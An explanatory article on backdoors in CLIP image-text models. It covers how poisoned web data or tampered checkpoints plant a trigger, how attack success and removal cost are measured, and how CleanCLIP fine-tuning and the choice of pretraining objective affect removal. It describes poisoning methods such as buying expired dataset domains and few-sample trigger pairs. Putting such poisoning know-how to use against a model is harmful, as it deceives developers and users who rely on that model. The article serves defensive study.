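# How the pretraining objective and dataset size affect the persistence of backdoors

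## What is a backdoor in a pretrained model, and how is one removed?

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a machine-learning model. When the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker has chosen. The trigger can be as small as a square of coloured noise in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests and its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

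Backdoors matter partly because most developers now start from a pretrained model instead of building one from scratch. Pretraining is the first, large-scale stage of training, in which a network adjusts its weights (its internal numbers) on millions or billions of examples, usually collected from the web without anyone checking them. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it for a shorter time on a smaller dataset chosen for a specific task. A backdoor that enters during pretraining passes into whatever people build on that model, unless fine-tuning or deliberate repair removes it.

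How hard a backdoor is to remove may depend on how the model was pretrained, particularly on the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and the amount of data. Most of the controlled evidence comes from CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions.

### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the finished model. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who runs the training. In data poisoning, the victim trains the model and the attacker can only add examples to the dataset. In model tampering, the attacker controls both the data and the loss, then offers the model for download.

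An attacker can poison web data with little work by buying expired domains. The publishers of large image-text datasets generally release a list of links and captions, and anyone who trains on the dataset downloads the images from those links. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that many of the linked domains had expired. Whoever buys such a domain decides which images later downloaders receive from it. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of roughly 400 million pairs, would cost $60. For Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a much smaller dataset used in many CLIP backdoor experiments, $1,000 would have bought at least 0.08% of the images, or about 2,600, which is more than those experiments usually poison.

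The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, which are stored in the published list, so they have to find images whose captions already mention the intended target. This is not much of an obstacle. Carlini and colleagues also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had carried out the attack and found none.

Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M that had carried over into a popular model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models. So when an experimenter describes part of CC3M as clean, it is safest to assume only that it does not contain the experimenter's own trigger.

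The other route is through the checkpoint, the file in which a developer saves a model's weights. In *BadNets* (2017), which introduced the image-patch trigger, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg recommended that people take pretrained models only from trusted sources and that repositories require digital signatures. *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating models and datasets as they load, still listed several places where an adversary could swap a file: in transit between provider, hub and user; in the user's storage; or at the hub.

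This kind of tampering takes little work. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's public CLIP model on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of which carried a trigger. The altered model gave the attacker's answer on 94.6% of triggered images. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, which someone downloading the model would probably not notice.

### Implantation, persistence and how to measure them

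A backdoor is implanted when training creates it, and it persists if it survives later training or a defence. A training method might make backdoors harder to implant but still leave any that do form hard to remove. A test of persistence therefore has to start with a model whose backdoor has been shown to work. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of backdoors in language-model agents, tests persistence this way by fine-tuning an already compromised model further on entirely clean data and checking whether the malicious behaviour remains.

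The poison count is the number of poisoned training examples, and the poison rate is that number divided by the size of the training set. If the training set doubles in size and the count stays the same, the rate halves.

Researchers measure the strength of a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Bansal and colleagues leave out images that actually show the target class, whereas *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) puts the trigger on every test image. With a thousand classes of equal size, this choice changes the ASR by at most 0.1 percentage points.

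A more serious limitation is that only someone who knows the trigger can measure ASR. An experimenter who planted the backdoor can track ASR during cleaning and stop at the best moment. Published cleaning results are therefore probably somewhat better than what a developer who downloaded a suspicious model and doesn't know the trigger would achieve.

Low ASR by itself proves little. Resetting all the weights to random values would remove any backdoor, along with everything else the model had learned. It is therefore necessary to look at clean accuracy too, meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Verma and colleagues count a model as cleaned when its ASR is at most 5%, and report how much accuracy it has lost relative to where it started. This gives a single measure, the removal cost. Among all the versions of the model that a cleaning procedure produces, take those with an ASR of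 5% or less, pick the most accurate, and compute

$$\text{removal cost} = \frac{\text{accuracy before cleaning} - \text{accuracy after cleaning}}{\text{accuracy before cleaning}}.$$

Suppose a poisoned model has a clean accuracy of 20% and an ASR of 99% (both figures are invented), and the developer saves a version after each pass through the cleaning data.

| Saved version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
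|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 19.5% | 60% |
| After pass 2 | 18.6% | 12% |
| After pass 3 | 17.0% | 4% |
| After pass 4 | 15.8% | 1% |

Only the last two versions qualify, and the version from pass 3 is the more accurate. The removal cost is (20 − 17) / 20, or 15%, although accuracy falls by only three percentage points. This result depends on the threshold. If the developer had tolerated an ASR of 15%, the version from pass 2 would have qualified and the cost would have been 7%. The removal cost is undefined for a procedure that never gets below the threshold, because the procedure has failed. The cost can also be negative, since further training sometimes improves a model.

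### How CLIP matches images with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. A final step converts both lists to the same dimension, so that each can be pictured as an arrow in a shared space, and scales every arrow to length one. The resulting lists are called embeddings. The cosine similarity between two of them is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when the arrows are at right angles.

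The encoders are trained on batches of N image-caption pairs. Each batch has N² possible combinations, of which N are genuine. The encoders learn to raise the similarity of the genuine pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict the words of each caption, but this scaled badly. Picking the right caption out of a batch is an easier task, and it taught the model to recognise objects with far less computation.

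After training, the model can classify images without having seen any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard test set, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder converts it to an embedding. Each photograph is assigned to the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's own embedding. Researchers typically write about 80 captions per class and average their embeddings. They also commonly keep only the image encoder and train a small classifier on its output.

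The image-text contrastive loss, which papers abbreviate as MMCL for multimodal contrastive loss, puts the matching task into a formula. Write $I_j$ for the embedding of the j-th image in the batch, $T_j$ for the embedding of its caption, and $\langle I_j, T_k\rangle$ for the cosine similarity between image j and caption k. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right).$$

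The first sum runs over the images. For each image, the numerator grows with the similarity between the image and its own caption, and the denominator adds up the same quantity over every caption in the batch. The fraction is therefore the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. Its logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and very negative when it is near 0, and the minus sign at the front turns this into a penalty. The second sum does the same for each caption, using the probability assigned to the right image. Dividing by 2N takes the average. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the fraction reacts to differences in similarity. CLIP adjusts it during training, starting from 0.07.

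This loss compares images only with captions. It has no term that compares two images or two captions.

### Why triggered images captioned "banana" plant a backdoor

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to attack models of this kind. They paste a trigger onto ordinary images and pair each image with a caption that describes the attacker's target. Bansal and colleagues used the same method with "banana" as the target. They added the trigger, a small noisy square, to photographs of dogs, cars, kitchens and mountains, and captioned each one "a photo of a banana".

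A batch of two pairs is enough to show what this does to the loss. Let one pair be the triggered dog with its banana caption, and the other an ordinary picture with the caption "a dog on a beach". Early on, the encoder goes by the content of the picture and gives the triggered dog a similarity of 0.3 with the dog caption and 0.1 with the banana caption (the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 0.07 the fraction for this image is

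$$\frac{e^{0.1/0.07}}{e^{0.1/0.07}+e^{0.3/0.07}} \approx 0.05,$$

and the penalty, −log 0.05, is about 2.9. If the encoder changes so that the two similarities trade places, the fraction rises to about 0.95 and the penalty falls to 0.06. Training follows the slope downwards, and here the slope leads towards the banana caption.

The poisoned pictures have nothing in common except the trigger, so the encoder can lower the penalty on all of them at once by learning to move any picture with the trigger towards "banana". It could in principle memorise each poisoned picture separately instead. Learning to respond to the trigger barely raises the penalty on the rest of the data, where the trigger hardly ever occurs.

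Carlini and Terzis point out that the text encoder could reduce the loss just as well by moving the banana caption towards the dog, which would leave the image encoder unharmed. To prevent this, they used many different captions that mention the target. Shifting the embeddings of all those captions is harder than shifting the response to one visual pattern, so training changes the image encoder instead. Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01% of CC3M, gave the attack a 50% success rate in zero-shot classification. Any two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated natural images. Earlier attacks on classifiers that learn from labelled data had typically needed to poison around 1% of the examples.

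Bansal and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger. BadNet, named after the 2017 paper, puts a 16-by-16-pixel patch of random noise at a random place in the image. Blended mixes the whole image with noise, at 80% image and 20% noise. WaNet warps the image slightly. The label-consistent attack adds the BadNet patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas, and leaves the captions unchanged. This last attack is harder to spot by eye and is the closest to what the buyer of an expired domain could do.

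### CleanCLIP

Defenders can filter the training data or screen inputs when the model is in use, but neither removes a backdoor from a trained model. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned examples have unusually few close neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, and that a standard outlier detector could clean a dataset the size of CC3M in 15 minutes on four GPUs. Such filtering helps only those who train the model themselves. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a way to screen inputs without access to the model's weights, by finding and neutralising suspicious regions of each image. It reports that the average attack success rate fell from 97.46% to 4.87% in one of its main settings.

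The usual way to remove a backdoor from a pretrained model is clean fine-tuning, which is further training on data believed to be free of poison. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues proposed CleanCLIP, the first clean fine-tuning method designed for CLIP. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, calls CleanCLIP a foundational contribution but notes that some backdoor behaviour may remain afterwards.

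CleanCLIP continues the training with two losses at once. One is the image-text contrastive loss from pretraining. The other is a within-modality self-supervised loss, or SSL, which compares images only with images and texts only with texts. For each image $I_j$ in the batch the procedure makes an altered copy $\tilde{I}_j$, using AutoAugment, a tool that applies changes such as rotation or a shift in colour. For each caption $T_j$ it makes an altered copy $\tilde{T}_j$ with a tool called EDA, which swaps, inserts or deletes words. The loss is

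$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde{I}_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,\tilde{I}_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle T_j,\tilde{T}_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle T_j,\tilde{T}_k\rangle/\tau}}\right).$$

It has the same shape as CLIP's loss. In the first sum an image has to find its own altered copy among the altered copies of all the images in the batch, and in the second a caption has to do likewise. CleanCLIP minimises a weighted total,

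$$\text{CleanCLIP loss} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}},$$

with both weights, a and b, set to 1 unless the experimenter chooses otherwise.

For the main experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on the 3 million pairs of CC3M, with a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) as the image encoder. They poisoned 1,500 of the pairs (0.05%). They then fine-tuned each poisoned model for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs from the same dataset, using one loss, the other, or both. Separately, they fine-tuned only the image encoder, without captions, on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 50 for each class.

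| Treatment | Clean accuracy (BadNet model) | ASR, BadNet | ASR, Blended | ASR, WaNet | ASR, label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 19.06% | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% |
| Image-text loss alone | 18.49% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% |
| Self-supervised loss alone | 13.05% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Both losses (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% |
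| Supervised, labelled images | 40.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.17% |

Further training on only clean examples with the original loss barely weakened the BadNet backdoor, whose attack success rate (ASR) went from 99.94% to 99.8%. Training with the self-supervised loss alone almost eliminated the backdoor, but the model lost nearly a third of its accuracy. Using both losses reduced the ASR to 10.46% and kept accuracy close to its original level.

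That last figure was a large improvement in 2023, but about one triggered image in ten is still classified as a banana, which is above the 5% threshold that Verma and colleagues later adopted. By that stricter standard, the self-supervised loss alone was the only treatment without labels that cleaned the BadNet model, with a removal cost of about 32%. Better settings can help. When Bansal and colleagues raised the weight on the self-supervised loss in tests with the Blended trigger, ASR fell steadily and accuracy barely changed.

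The cleaning data made a considerable difference too. With 10,000 clean pairs in place of 100,000, CleanCLIP left the BadNet backdoor at 53%, and with 50,000 it still stood at 50%, although Blended and WaNet had dropped below 6% with the smallest set. Visible patches seem to be the stubborn case. Clean pairs from a different source gave mixed results: with captions from the MSCOCO dataset the BadNet figure was 29.31%, with SBU Captions it was 2.5%, and in both cases accuracy fell to about 15%. On the tampered copy of OpenAI's model, fine-tuning on 250,000 clean pairs cut ASR from 94.6% to 17% and left accuracy at 57%. An ASR quoted for "CleanCLIP" therefore describes one trigger, one cleaning set and one group of settings. (Bansal and colleagues also varied the poison count and the size of the pretraining set, which raises issues of its own.)

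Supervised fine-tuning's apparent lead in the table is misleading, because its 40.86% is the accuracy of a classifier trained on ImageNet labels and cannot be compared with the zero-shot accuracy of a model that never saw those labels. Supervised fine-tuning also changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, so the two are probably no longer aligned well enough for zero-shot use. It is an option for a developer who has labelled data and one fixed task in mind.

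Removing the backdoor requires changing the encoder. When Bansal and colleagues froze the poisoned encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it with clean ImageNet data, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 89.81%. The same classifier on an encoder cleaned with CleanCLIP had an ASR of 3.73%. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on just 5,000 labelled images reduced the BadNet ASR to zero, but accuracy was only 12.43%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have lost the backdoor along with much of its pretraining through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new.

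### Why the added loss breaks the association

Embedding distances give some idea of what CleanCLIP changes. Bansal and colleagues took 500 ImageNet photographs, made a copy of each with the Blended trigger, and computed the average distance between the two versions, defined as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The trigger is faint, and in a model trained without poisoned data the distance was only 0.4 (a similarity of 0.8). In the poisoned model it was 1.62 (a similarity of about 0.19), and the triggered copies formed their own cluster. The distance was 0.57 after CleanCLIP and 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning.

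The distance between the embeddings of a triggered image and its clean version is only a rough guide to how dangerous a backdoor is. The supervised model had the larger distance of the two models but the lower attack success rate (ASR). A trigger can move an image's embedding away from that of the clean version without moving it close to "banana".

In the poisoned model, the triggered images were also far from real photographs of bananas, at a distance of 1.5. So the encoder had learned to match triggered images with the banana caption without representing them the way it represents real bananas. This is to be expected from a loss that compares images with captions and never with other images.

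It also helps explain the rows of the table. Clean pairs do not contain the trigger, and the image-text loss on them is already fairly low. Lowering it further does not require changing how the encoder responds to the trigger, so the backdoor survives. The self-supervised loss, by contrast, trains the encoder on a task that pretraining did not include, which is to identify an image from a distorted copy without a caption. To do this, the encoder has to reorganize its features around the visible content of each image, which disrupts the associations it learned between images and captions. This damages the legitimate associations as well as the planted one, which would explain why accuracy falls to 13.05%. When the image-text loss is also used, the clean pairs preserve the legitimate associations, but nothing in the data preserves the planted one.

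Bansal and colleagues explain it in much the same way, but more briefly. They say that learning each modality independently weakens the false link, while the image-text loss preserves the true ones. The results fit this explanation well, but the support is indirect because the experiments measured outputs and distances between embeddings and did not trace the rule inside the network.

The explanation also assumes that the model was not trained with the self-supervised loss before cleaning. Bansal and colleagues did pretrain models on poisoned data with the combined loss, which failed to prevent the backdoor for three of the four triggers, but they did not report trying to clean those models.

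## Does adding a self-supervised loss to CLIP pretraining make backdoors harder to remove?

Verma and colleagues made a comparison that Bansal and colleagues had not. They pretrained CLIP models on poisoned data, some with only the image-text contrastive loss and others with a combined objective that adds the within-modality self-supervised loss. They then tried to remove the backdoors from all the models with CleanCLIP. In the main experiment, the contrastive-only models lost their backdoors and kept their accuracy, while the models trained with the combined objective lost between a sixth and almost half of their accuracy.

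Verma and colleagues first posted the work in November 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published it in 2025. A workshop version, *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, described the combined objective as "a better alternative" to CLIP's own loss. Several successors to CLIP, such as SLIP, add a self-supervised loss because it tends to improve zero-shot accuracy. A developer who does the same could unknowingly make backdoors much harder to remove later.

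### The experiment

Verma and colleagues kept most of the original CleanCLIP set-up, including the ResNet-50 image encoder, the BadNet patch and the "banana" target. They trained on two datasets, CC3M and CC6M, and poisoned 0.05% of the pairs in each (1,500 and 3,000 pairs). CC6M consists of six million pairs from the larger Conceptual 12M dataset, as many as their computing resources allowed. They created the false captions by putting "banana" into CLIP's 80 standard caption templates, so a picture of a helicopter in a museum received the caption "a drawing of a banana".

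Pretraining with each of the two objectives on each of the two datasets gives four models. Before cleaning, the backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) between 99.03% and 99.98% in all four, so it was almost equally strong in each.

The starting accuracies are also close, because Verma and colleagues matched them. For each dataset, they took the contrastive-only model at its peak accuracy and the combined-objective checkpoint with the nearest accuracy. They report that the combined objective could reach a higher accuracy, which they gave up to make the effect of cleaning easier to compare. The match is almost exact on CC6M, but on CC3M the combined-objective model starts a full point ahead. They also used batches of 256 pairs for the contrastive loss but 128 for the combined objective.

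They cleaned each model by fine-tuning it for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The outcome depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, so they tried many values. Both CC3M models got the same 13 learning rates. On CC6M, the contrastive-only model got 12 and the combined-objective model got 23. They measured accuracy and ASR after every pass and treated each resulting version as a candidate. On CC6M, this gave 460 candidates for the combined-objective model and 240 for the contrastive-only model, so the combined-objective model's worse result did not come from a less thorough search.

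### Accuracy before and after cleaning

For each model, the table gives the most accurate version with an ASR of 5% or less. The last column is the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Pretraining objective | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Contrastive only | 16.00% | 16.49% | −3.1% |
| CC3M | Combined | 17.04% | 14.16% | 16.9% |
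| CC6M | Contrastive only | 23.76% | 24.04% | −1.2% |
| CC6M | Combined | 23.86% | 13.05% | 45.3% |

Both models trained with only the contrastive objective became slightly more accurate while losing their backdoors. The accuracy of the model trained with the combined objective on CC3M fell from 17.04% to 14.16%, a relative drop of about 17%, which Verma and colleagues round to 20%.

On CC6M the two models began a tenth of a point apart and ended 11 points apart. The cleaned combined-objective model is even less accurate than the cleaned contrastive-only model that had half as much pretraining data. (The cost is much higher on CC6M than on CC3M, but the poison count doubled along with the dataset, so this says little about size by itself.)

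Verma and colleagues describe CleanCLIP as ineffective for the combined objective, although it did bring the ASR of both combined-objective models below 5%. Doing so required a trade-off that most developers would not want to make.

The contrastive-only results are better than those of Bansal and colleagues, whose CleanCLIP model on CC3M still had an ASR of 10.46% after ten passes at a learning rate of 0.00001. On CC3M, Verma and colleagues tried learning rates from that value up to 400 times as large, and trained for twice as long. The earlier, weaker result was therefore probably due more to the settings than to the method. Fine-tuning with only one of CleanCLIP's two losses did not work for either kind of model, because the ASR fell only when accuracy also dropped sharply.

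The main weakness of the table is that each row describes a single pretrained model. Verma and colleagues do not report repeating the pretraining with different random seeds, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs. The gap of 46 percentage points on CC6M is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps might not be.

### An existing checkpoint, another encoder and another attack

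Verma and colleagues repeated the comparison in three other settings, all with 3,000 poisoned pairs in CC6M.

| Setting | Removal cost, contrastive only | Removal cost, combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison added to an existing CLIP checkpoint | 17% | 33% | 16 points |
| ViT image encoder | 30% | 41% | 11 points |
| Label-consistent poison | −10% | 16% | 26 points |

In all three settings, cleaning reduced accuracy more for the model trained with the combined objective than for the contrastive-only model. But the gap was smaller than the 46 points in the main CC6M experiment, and in two of the settings the contrastive-only model also lost a good deal of accuracy.

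The first setting is the closest to common practice. Verma and colleagues took a CLIP model that others had pretrained and trained two copies further on the poisoned data at a very low learning rate, one with the contrastive loss and the other with the combined objective. Both copies had an accuracy of about 60%, far above the 24% of the models trained from scratch. Cleaning lowered accuracy to roughly 50% for the contrastive copy and 40% for the other.

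Both copies came from the same checkpoint, so their original pretraining cannot explain the difference. They differed in the loss used while the backdoor was forming. This suggests that a developer who adds a self-supervised loss when adapting a public model to unchecked data could face the same problem as one who pretrains with it.

In the same test, the model trained with the combined objective started with a weaker backdoor than the other model (an ASR of 90.24% against 99.20%), but its backdoor was about twice as hard to remove. Starting ASR is evidently a poor guide to how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

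Bansal and colleagues had also cleaned a backdoored copy of OpenAI's model. They lost only 1.4 points of accuracy, but the ASR was still 17%. Verma and colleagues reduced the ASR of the contrastive copy to below 5% but lost about ten points of accuracy. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different amounts of poisoned and clean data, but it suggests that most of a backdoor can be removed with little loss of accuracy, while removing the rest can lower accuracy much more.

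The second setting replaces the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence. Many current CLIP models use a ViT. Cleaning the contrastive-only ViT model lowered its accuracy by 30%, whereas the ResNet-50 trained on the same data with the same loss had lost nothing. Changing the encoder increased the accuracy drop from cleaning by about 31 points, and adding the self-supervised loss increased it by another 11, so the architecture mattered more than the objective in this comparison. Some of the difference might come from how Verma and colleagues searched for learning rates, since they list the ones they tried for their other cleaning runs but not for the ViT. Still, a CLIP model trained with only the contrastive loss is not necessarily easy to clean.

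In the third setting, the label-consistent attack, the two models started with nearly the same accuracy (22.96% and 23.09%) and attack success rate (88.27% and 88.01%). Cleaning raised the accuracy of the contrastive-only model to about 25% and lowered the accuracy of the model with the added self-supervised loss to about 19%.

This last attack uses the same kind of noisy patch as all the other tests. Verma and colleagues did not try the Blended or WaNet triggers, so the comparison between objectives covers only visible patches.

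### How firm is the 45% figure?

The accuracy lost in removing a backdoor is only the smallest loss found so far, and better settings might reduce it. Verma and colleagues looked for such settings using the model pretrained on CC6M with the combined objective.

Longer training helped the most. Raising the limit from 20 passes over the cleaning data to 100 reduced the drop in accuracy from 45% to about 24%. The paper still counts this as a failure, which is reasonable because the contrastive-only model lost no accuracy in 20 passes. But almost half of the original drop came from stopping too early, and the paper does not report whether more than 100 passes would reduce it further.

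With the cleaning set doubled to 200,000 pairs, the drop in performance from removing the backdoor rose to about 90%, which would leave the model nearly useless. This is puzzling, because more clean data should not make a backdoor harder to remove. The likely cause is the choice of learning rates. The search with the larger set included 14 values, but none between 0.0001 and 0.001, where the main search had four. If the best setting lies in that range, the second search missed it. The 90% figure therefore probably reflects the method's sensitivity to learning rate rather than the effect of more cleaning data.

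They also raised the weight of the self-supervised loss during cleaning to two, four, six and eight times its usual value. This had helped Bansal and colleagues with the Blended trigger, but here it produced no clear trend, and none of these settings cleaned the model without a large loss of accuracy. This search was also coarse, because they tried only four learning rates for each weight.

None of these tests closed the gap between the two objectives, but they make its size uncertain. On CC6M, removing the backdoor lowered accuracy by at least about 25 points more with the combined objective under the best settings that Verma and colleagues found, and by 46 points more under their standard settings.

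### Knowing when to stop

A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR, so they have to use clean accuracy alone to choose which version of the model to keep.

Verma and colleagues plotted accuracy and ASR for each pass of every cleaning run. For the contrastive-only model on CC6M, ASR fell smoothly and settled at a low level while accuracy held. Higher learning rates, within the range they tried, lowered ASR further without hurting accuracy. A developer with such a model can simply train for as long as the budget allows and keep the last version.

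The combined-objective model's accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) changed erratically during training. In the three runs that Verma and colleagues show in detail, the best version with a low ASR appeared partway through, and further training could both lower the accuracy and bring the backdoor back.

Suppose that such a model has an accuracy of 15% and an ASR of 4% after the ninth pass, and an accuracy of 14.5% and an ASR of 30% after the twentieth (these figures are invented). The developer can observe only the accuracies, and a half-point difference is no reason to suspect that the backdoor has returned. Keeping the most accurate version doesn't solve the problem, because that may be the poisoned model before any cleaning. Choosing a learning rate is difficult for the same reason. A higher rate may remove more of the backdoor but may also do more damage to accuracy, and the developer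 can observe only the damage.

The accuracy losses from removal in the tables therefore understate the practical difference between the objectives. For the contrastive-only model on CC6M, a developer who keeps the last version should do about as well as the published figure. For the combined-objective model, the same developer would probably either lose more than 45% of the accuracy or keep a working backdoor. Verma and colleagues do not report results for a fixed stopping rule, so the size of the extra accuracy loss is unknown.

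### Five poisoned pairs in the cleaning data

CleanCLIP also assumes that the cleaning data contains no poison. This is a strong assumption if the data comes from the web, particularly if it comes from the same collection that poisoned the model. Verma and colleagues tested it by putting five or ten poisoned pairs, with the original trigger, among the 100,000 cleaning pairs. Five pairs make a poison rate of 0.005%, a tenth of the pretraining rate.

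Even five poisoned examples in the cleaning data made cleaning less effective for both objectives. The contrastive-only models kept their accuracy, but their ASR fell only to 30–50%. The combined-objective model trained on CC6M could still reach an ASR below 5%, but its accuracy would fall by about 80%, to around 5%. On CC3M, no version of the combined-objective model had an ASR below 90%.

The five poisoned pairs matter even though, in batches of 128, fewer than one batch in 150 contains one. The model has already learned to link the trigger to "banana", so the pairs only have to maintain that link. The image-text loss on them is low as long as the encoder moves triggered images towards "banana". If cleaning weakens that response, the loss on the pairs rises, and the next training step that includes one of them strengthens the response again. Completely clean data has no pairs that would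 do this. Verma and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from the loss.

On CC3M, the combined-objective model may have kept its ASR above 90% partly because the training steps were too small to change it much. Verma and colleagues tried eight learning rates for this test, none above 0.00003. When they cleaned the same models with pure data, they tried 13 values up to 0.004, and only one was as low as those used here. The contrastive-only model did improve at the same low rates, so the objectives still differ. The CC6M result is more trustworthy because the learning rates went up to 0.0007.

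This may be the study's most worrying finding for developers. The models that were supposed to be easy to clean still had an attack success rate of 30% to 50%, which is high enough for the backdoor to be a serious threat.

### The earlier test of the combined objective

Bansal and colleagues had already pretrained CLIP with the combined objective in 2023, but their aim was to test whether the self-supervised loss, which helps remove a backdoor after training, would also stop one from forming. They used the same dataset, poison count and four triggers as in their main experiment.

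| Trigger | Accuracy, contrastive only | Accuracy, combined | ASR, contrastive only | ASR, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.06% | 16.62% | 99.94% | 90.72% |
| Blended | 18.33% | 18.51% | 99.45% | 99.16% |
| WaNet | 18.83% | 16.92% | 99.17% | 88.42% |
| Label-consistent | 19.33% | 18.47% | 83.58% | 0.01% |

Bansal and colleagues concluded that the combined objective is a poor defence. This does not contradict the later study, because they measured how well the backdoor was implanted, while Verma and colleagues measured how well it survived attempts to remove it. The two studies also partly agree on implantation. In all eight pairs of starting ASRs they report, the combined objective has the lower ASR, though often by less than a percentage point. The added loss seems to make a backdoor slightly weaker at first but considerably harder to remove later.

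The accuracies are harder to reconcile. Verma and colleagues say that "stronger" objectives, meaning those with higher zero-shot accuracy, are linked to backdoors that are harder to remove. But in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, the combined objective was less accurate for three of the four triggers and only 0.18 points more accurate for the fourth, Blended. Their contrastive-only BadNet model also reached 19.06% on CC3M, while Verma and colleagues reached at most 16.00% with the same loss, encoder and number of passes. The two groups used different batch sizes and learning rates for that model, which may account for the difference.

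So it is not clear that the combined objective is stronger at this scale. Two objectives are also too few to establish a general link between accuracy and how hard backdoors are to remove. Verma and colleagues tested one added loss, at nearly equal accuracy, and their evidence is about that loss.

The two studies' real disagreement is about whether the label-consistent attack implants a backdoor under the combined objective. Bansal and colleagues found that it failed completely, with an ASR of 0.01%. Verma and colleagues measured an ASR of 88.01% before cleaning, almost the same as the 88.27% of the contrastive-only model. Their model therefore had a backdoor to remove, so their cleaning test on this attack is valid and the 16% loss of accuracy they found is meaningful.

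In this attack most of the poisoned images do show bananas, so the encoder can match them to their captions without using the patch, whereas in the other attacks the patch is the only useful clue. The self-supervised loss rewards features that survive rotation and changes of colour, which may favour the shape of the fruit over a square of noise. This would explain the result of Bansal and colleagues, but Verma and colleagues should then have seen the same failure, and they did not.

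Bansal and colleagues used 1,500 poisoned pairs in three million, and Verma and colleagues used 3,000 in six million, so the poisoning rate was the same but the count doubled. Verma and colleagues also used twice the initial learning rate. If the attack is near the threshold for success, any of these differences could affect the result. Chance could too, since each study reports only one model for this attack and objective. On current evidence, a developer should not rely on the combined objective to block label-consistent poison.

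## Why would the objective matter, and what else could explain the result?

Verma and colleagues think that the combined objective implants the backdoor more firmly, so cleaning has more to undo. "Firmly" must mean something other than how often the attack works, because the attack success rate (ASR) before cleaning was slightly lower in the combined-objective models than in the contrastive-only ones. So far, the main evidence that the backdoors were more firmly implanted is that they were hard to remove, which is the result the hypothesis is meant to explain.

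At least two other explanations fit the main result. One is that cleaning fails because it repeats the pretraining loss. CleanCLIP's self-supervised task is new to a contrastive-only model, but a combined-objective model was trained on it throughout pretraining. The other is that a combined-objective model loses accuracy in any aggressive fine-tuning, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

Removal cost alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because it depends on both how much fine-tuning it takes to bring ASR down to 5% and how quickly the model loses accuracy during that fine-tuning. Suppose a hypothetical model needs 2,000 steps and loses 2% of its accuracy per thousand steps, for a removal cost of 4%. Another model might have a removal cost of 12% because its backdoor takes 6,000 steps to remove, or because it loses 6% per thousand steps over the same 2,000 steps. In the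 second case, the model is more fragile, but its backdoor is no harder to remove.

### How the trigger could become a stable image feature

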